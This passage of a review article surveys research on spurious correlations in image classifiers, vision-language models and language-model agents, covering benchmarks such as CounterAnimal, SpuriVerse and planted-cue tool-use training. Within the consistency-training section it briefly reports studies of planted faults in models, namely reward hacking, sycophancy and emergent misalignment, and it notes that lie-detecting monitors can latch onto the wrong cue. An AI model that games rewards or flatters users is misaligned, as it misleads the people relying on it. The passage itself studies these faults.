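Here I_Q(Y; B | F) is how much information the background B gives about the label Y once the object F is known. Q ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the joint distribution of label and background and that of label and object. Taking the minimum over Q excludes information that the background and object provide only in combination.

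Images contain too many pixels for the researchers to calculate this directly, so they used a neural network to sort the objects and the backgrounds into a small number of clusters, then counted how often each combination of clusters occurred with each label. They compared unbalanced datasets with versions that had equal numbers of images in every group. The two Dominoes datasets pair cars and trucks with the digits 0 and 1, with different degrees of imbalance.

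| Dataset | Measure, unbalanced | Measure, balanced | Worst-group accuracy, unbalanced | Worst-group accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 0.0001 | 29.8% | 86.6% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 0.0002 | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 0.246 | 79.8% | 86.9% |

Balancing lowered the measure and raised worst-group accuracy in every dataset, as the researchers expected. But the measure doesn't work for comparing datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same value before balancing, yet their worst-group accuracies differ by 61 points.

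The estimates also conflict with the measure's definition. In a balanced dataset the digit doesn't predict the label, so the measure should be zero, but for Dominoes 2.0 it is 0.246. An exact calculation would give zero for Dominoes at any correlation strength, because the picture of the car or truck already determines the label. The estimates are positive because the clusters lose much of the difference between cars and trucks. They could still be useful if a classifier has trouble learning the same details that the clusters lose, but Halder and colleagues did not test this. The researchers acknowledge that small changes to a dataset can greatly affect the result, and that using the measure requires first separating the cue from the object.

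### Do planted cues exaggerate the problem?

Artificial data is useful because the experimenter knows the right answer and can change one attribute at a time. None of the studies of real photographs achieves this as well. Cutting and pasting damages the image, sorting photographs into groups leaves other differences between them, and searching for photographs that show a cue without its object produces a selected set of failures.

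Datasets like Dominoes exaggerate how completely networks ignore the object, because their cue is large, simple and often perfectly reliable. The coloured-patch experiment shows that a weaker cue can be nearly harmless at the same correlation strength. A random background lowered the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's score by only six points. But SpuCoAnimals shows that networks can also score well below chance on real photographs when the correlation is strong and they have no pretraining.

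Planted cues may make repairing a model look easier than it is. Most of the methods that work on Dominoes require knowing the cue, or having images in which it is absent or misleading. An experimenter can generate as many of these images as necessary, but a developer whose hummingbird classifier responds to feeders must first discover that feeders are the problem, and then find photographs of feeders without hummingbirds.

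## Do large language and vision models still rely on such cues?

Large models still rely on such cues. Vision-language models, which connect images with text, do worse on objects in unusual settings, and language models can learn to act on a planted phrase much as small classifiers learn to use a digit. In the planted-cue experiments, both learn the cue because it predicts the right output in training. But large models are pretrained on huge datasets before fine-tuning, and a user can specify in words which attribute matters. They can also pick up cues from a reward or a stored memory, as well as from labelled examples.

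### Polar bears on grass

A CLIP model can label a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a vulture", with no further training. Most tests of background reliance use cues found in ImageNet, which may not be the cues that CLIP models learn from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test called CounterAnimal around a CLIP model's own mistakes:

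1. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and removed the unclear ones.
2. They labelled each photograph's background by hand, as snow, grass, sky and so on.
3. They ran one CLIP model and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds.
4. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

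This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. The table compares CLIP with other models.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | 400 million web images | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
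| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion web images | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion web images | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 2 billion web images | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 billion filtered web images | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first row exaggerates the problem because the researchers chose the photographs based on that model's failures. The other models also did worse on the hard photographs, but the background may not be the only reason. A vulture is harder to see in a tree than against the sky, and the selection favours anything that makes a photograph difficult. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues alone cannot account for the gaps. A more controlled test shows the same object on every background, as *Concept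 Regions Matter* (2025) does for 33 kinds of object, from elephants to dishwashers.

Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two early chat models that use a CLIP model to process images. With 20 possible labels for each photograph, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% and LLaVA's from 40.1% to 30.1%. Most CLIP models' accuracy fell by more percentage points, but LLaVA lost a quarter of its correct answers, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 18%. The CLIP scores printed beside them are identical to those from the test with 1,000 labels, so the two sets of scores are probably not directly comparable.

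### Do larger models rely less on cues?

Among the CLIP models trained on two billion images, the larger ones lost fewer points. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion images reduced ViT-L/14's drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data help, but that more data alone does not. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real examples of a class from misleading images, including images of 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet.

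Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size and data in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public models with up to 3.6 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned for the tasks. CelebA has one cue, gender, while UrbanCars has two, the background and an added object. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

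| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have better training data too, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars average combines large gains and large losses. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew.

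Such swings may reflect a bias toward one answer rather than reliance on cues. UrbanCars has only two answers, so a model that tends to call every vehicle a country car will fail on the urban ones whatever the background. The wording of the prompts also mattered, since a different set raised the correlation with model size from 0.05 to 0.19.

Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on pictures where both cues agreed with the car, but at only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. This may partly explain the disagreement with CounterAnimal, whose natural photographs don't combine two deliberately misleading cues.

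Both studies favour carefully filtered data, but the evidence is mixed. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on one curated collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute this 25-point difference to curation alone, but the models also differed in design. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because they are, respectively, filtered and unfiltered collections from the same source. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA models trained on the filtered data scored 81.1%, against 52.7% for those trained on the unfiltered data.

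### Umbrellas in the sunshine

Chat models answer open questions about pictures, so a cue can mislead them about much more than an object's name. If a picture shows a person holding an umbrella, a model may answer that it is raining even when the sun is visible. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 cases of this kind. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and asked GPT-4o which errors might come from a spurious correlation. People checked its suggestions and kept 194.

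For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. The table shows accuracy for five of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Original pictures with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
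|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score on the original pictures is low by design, because they were chosen from cases it got wrong. The result for o3 is better evidence, since o3 was not used to select the cases. But the ordinary questions differ from the ones in these cases, so the cue may not explain the whole gap. The collection also covers more than spurious mechanisms in the sense used here. In over a third of the cases, the model was distracted by the most prominent thing in the picture, which need not have predicted anything in training.

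The larger Llama model did better on misleading pictures, but it improved almost as much on ordinary questions, so the gap between the two scores stayed at about 43 points. Qwen2.5-VL's gap also barely changed, from 36.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 35.8 at 32 billion.

When the researchers told GPT-4o that the image might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them before answering, its accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 42.9% to 58.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead raised it to 48.4%.

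Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on generated pictures for some of the cues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on original pictures with other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn to ignore distractions in general. But every training picture contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, so the model could instead have learned to reject whichever answer the scene suggests most strongly. With only two or three options per question on average, rejecting one would often be enough. The model also lost about 14 points on ordinary questions, which fits this explanation.

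Researchers in 2026 still treat the problem as open. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove links between objects and their usual backgrounds from trained models. *MMGist* (2026) looks at cues in the questions themselves by giving five models, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only the text of questions about pictures. They answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a collection of questions about diagrams. A high score on AI2D is therefore weak evidence that a model understands diagrams, though this result doesn't prove that the models ignore diagrams when they have them.

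### A cue for the wrong tool

Nobody controls which cues a web-scale collection contains, so the vision studies have to infer them from models' errors. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three researchers with SpuriVerse, instead plants the cue, as Dominoes does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

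The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems. In each run, the researchers added one of three cues to every factual question: a line resembling a web-index reference, the bracketed word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. None of these cues affects whether a question requires a search. The researchers then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured how often it searched the web.

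| Cue used in training | Harder problems (DeepMath), with / without the cue | School problems (GSM8K), with / without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Web-index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| "Reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

In models trained without a cue, the same additions changed the search rate by less than two points. The problems were identical apart from the cue, so this is clear evidence of a spurious mechanism. An ordinary accuracy test could miss it. On the school problems, the web-index line made the model search 40% of the time but lowered its accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

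The researchers varied what share of the questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, to find out how reliable the cue had to be. The table gives the increase in the search rate.

| Share of cued training questions that called for search | DeepMath, points | GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
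| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and largely gone at 70%. Exceptions to the cue helped here, as they do for image classifiers. Examples without the easy cue similarly helped student models in the parity experiment on distillation. But the threshold comes from one cue and one training run at each level, so it may differ for other cues or longer training.

When Yang and colleagues instead added cues that suggest programming to the mathematics problems, the model did not use Python much more on factual questions. They propose that a model learns to associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. When the researchers added the programming cues to factual questions, the search rate rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's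 meaning mattered too.

This pattern fits their explanation, but two tools are too few to establish it, since Search and Python differ in many ways besides how well the model learned them. The finding that meaning matters differs from Dominoes. A small network trained from random weights starts with no association between a handwritten 1 and a truck, whereas a pretrained language model already associates a web-index line with searching.

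The remedy was a second reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and each tool call and judged whether the tool was necessary. The total reward became

(1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls).

With this reward, none of the cues raised the search rate on mathematics problems by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall. The original reward did not indicate which property of a question should determine the choice of tool. The judge supplies that information, as group labels do for an image classifier, so the method depends on the judge's decisions being correct.

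### Training a model on its own answers

Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself across different prompts or repeated attempts. Unlike training with a reward, it needs neither a correct answer nor a judge. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how it affects faults that a model already has, including reliance on a planted cue. They fine-tuned open models on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned "ambiance" had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, then tested them on reviews in which the relationship was reversed.

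They used five methods that use the model itself to generate new training answers. One of them samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest probability. For comparison, they also planted three other faults: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training on harmful advice), and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes).

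| Planted fault | Runs | Share of runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Reliance on "ambiance" | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

The paper's title therefore describes the result for sycophancy but not for the planted cue, which consistency training neither entrenched nor removed. This would be expected if a model's own answers contain no new information about whether the ambiance or the food should decide the score. However, a figure of 50% means only that there was no overall tendency, and some runs may have improved while others worsened.

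Africa and Mani also proved that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers makes the fault more common if its probability rises with score, and rarer if its probability falls. In most of their measurements, that probability barely changed with score, so selection should have had little effect. They attribute most of the changes they observed to differences between the full set of generated answers and the model's usual output.

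Two further methods compare a clean prompt with one that contains a biasing cue. Bias-augmented consistency training trains the model to give the same answer to both, and activation consistency training trains its internal activations to match. The first method lowered the planted fault by 13.2 points on average and improved 14 of 20 runs. The second raised it by 9.5 points and improved only six. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance. There is more reason to expect the first method to work, because it penalises the model when the cue changes its answer.

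### Cues in stored memories

An agent can also act on a spurious link without any change to its weights. Many agents keep notes on earlier tasks and search them for help with the current one. An agent that often heats food, for example, will have many notes that mention a microwave. It may go to the microwave whenever it retrieves one of these notes, even if the current task doesn't require one.

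*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested four memory systems on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. It distinguishes three sources of spurious links:

- A recorded common cause, such as the type of task, influences both which notes the agent retrieves and which action is right.
- An unrecorded common cause, such as a user's unstated preference, does the same.
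- The rule for saving notes creates a link. If an agent saves a note only when a task was unusual or successful, the two properties can become correlated among the saved notes even if they are unrelated in general.

The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks. The last three columns give the share of test cases in which the agent's reasoning followed the spurious link.

| Memory system | Accuracy on clean tasks | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Saving rule |
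|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory made the agent more accurate on clean tasks but also much more likely to follow a spurious link. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because an agent with no memory cannot follow a misleading note. The labels for which links are spurious are less certain than in Dominoes, because an algorithm inferred them from statistical associations and the order of events. In Dominoes, the experimenter plants the digit and so knows that it is irrelevant.

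The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how the system stores and ranks notes. Each note has a list of numbers representing its meaning. CAMEL assumes that this list is roughly the sum of the note's own content and the context in which the agent wrote it, so it subtracts the average of all notes from the same step:

adjusted note = note − average note from that step.

For example, if two notes from one step are (1, 5) and (−1, 5), subtracting their average, (0, 5), removes the shared 5 and leaves adjusted notes of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL also ranks notes lower if their relevance depends on directions that mainly distinguish one step from another.

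On the household tasks with G-Memory and Llama 4, CAMEL reduced the three spurious rates from 41.9% to 22.9%, from 57.6% to 38.3%, and from 34.2% to 15.8%. Accuracy on clean tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. The agents still followed many spurious links, and an attacker who knew the method could weaken it. Subtracting the average would also remove useful information if the shared context were relevant to the next decision.

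### Naming the intended attribute

Unlike an image classifier trained on Dominoes, which can't be told to "look at the vehicle", a language model can take instructions. These can help even when the training examples leave the intended attribute ambiguous. Suppose a developer wants a model to separate code from prose, but all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on such passages learned to separate the languages instead.

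Preliminary experiments, mostly run by AI systems, repeated this test with pairs drawn from 37 attributes. Each attribute received a strength score, much like a chess rating, such that

expected preference for attribute A over B = strength of A − strength of B.

Here "preference" means how strongly the model follows A when the two attributes disagree. The scores predicted the winner in 92% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Attributes that affect a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn to detect something else that happened to accompany lies in its training data.

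Describing the intended attribute in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model rely on it more, but had little effect on a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations, a kind of monitor that needs less compute. Adding examples in which the intended and spurious attributes indicated different labels also helped, and the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data.

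Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, train models to follow such descriptions. The same text appears with different instructions, and the correct response depends on the instruction:

- If the instruction is to focus on the core feature, to ignore a cue, or doesn't mention any attribute, the target is the true label y.
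- If the instruction is to focus on the cue, the target is yₛ, the label that goes with the cue.

Training then minimises the average of

−log p(target | task instruction, focus instruction, text).

For example, a review might praise a restaurant's ambiance but complain about its food, and have the true label "negative" even though "ambiance" usually goes with "positive". The model should answer "negative" if told to ignore ambiance and "positive" if told to focus on it. Always using the same attribute would get half of these cases wrong, so the model has to learn to use both and choose between them.

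Lamb and colleagues report that their models followed the instructions on several language tasks, including for attributes that no training instruction had mentioned. In their controlled experiments, however, the cue did not predict the true label in the training data, and balanced data of this kind already discourages reliance on a cue. The method adds the ability to change the intended attribute after training, but a user still has to know which cue to name.

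### From the tested models to current ones

The planted-cue experiments on language models used open models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the chat models in the SpuriVerse comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have since replaced them, so o3's accuracy of about 50% on misleading pictures is not an estimate of how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

These results do not by themselves show that larger models rely on such cues. A reward that checks only final answers does not penalise a model of any size for using a cue that never leads to a wrong answer. A larger model may still start with a stronger preference for the intended attribute, because its pretraining data included many situations in which the cue fails. But it may also detect subtler cues that a small model would miss. The UrbanCars results are a reason not to assume that the benefit of pretraining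 will always be the larger effect.

A high score on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will be reliable elsewhere, even if the model is very capable. When developers test an agent by changing a suspected cue, they need to compare its actions as well as its answers, because an agent can search unnecessarily and still answer correctly.
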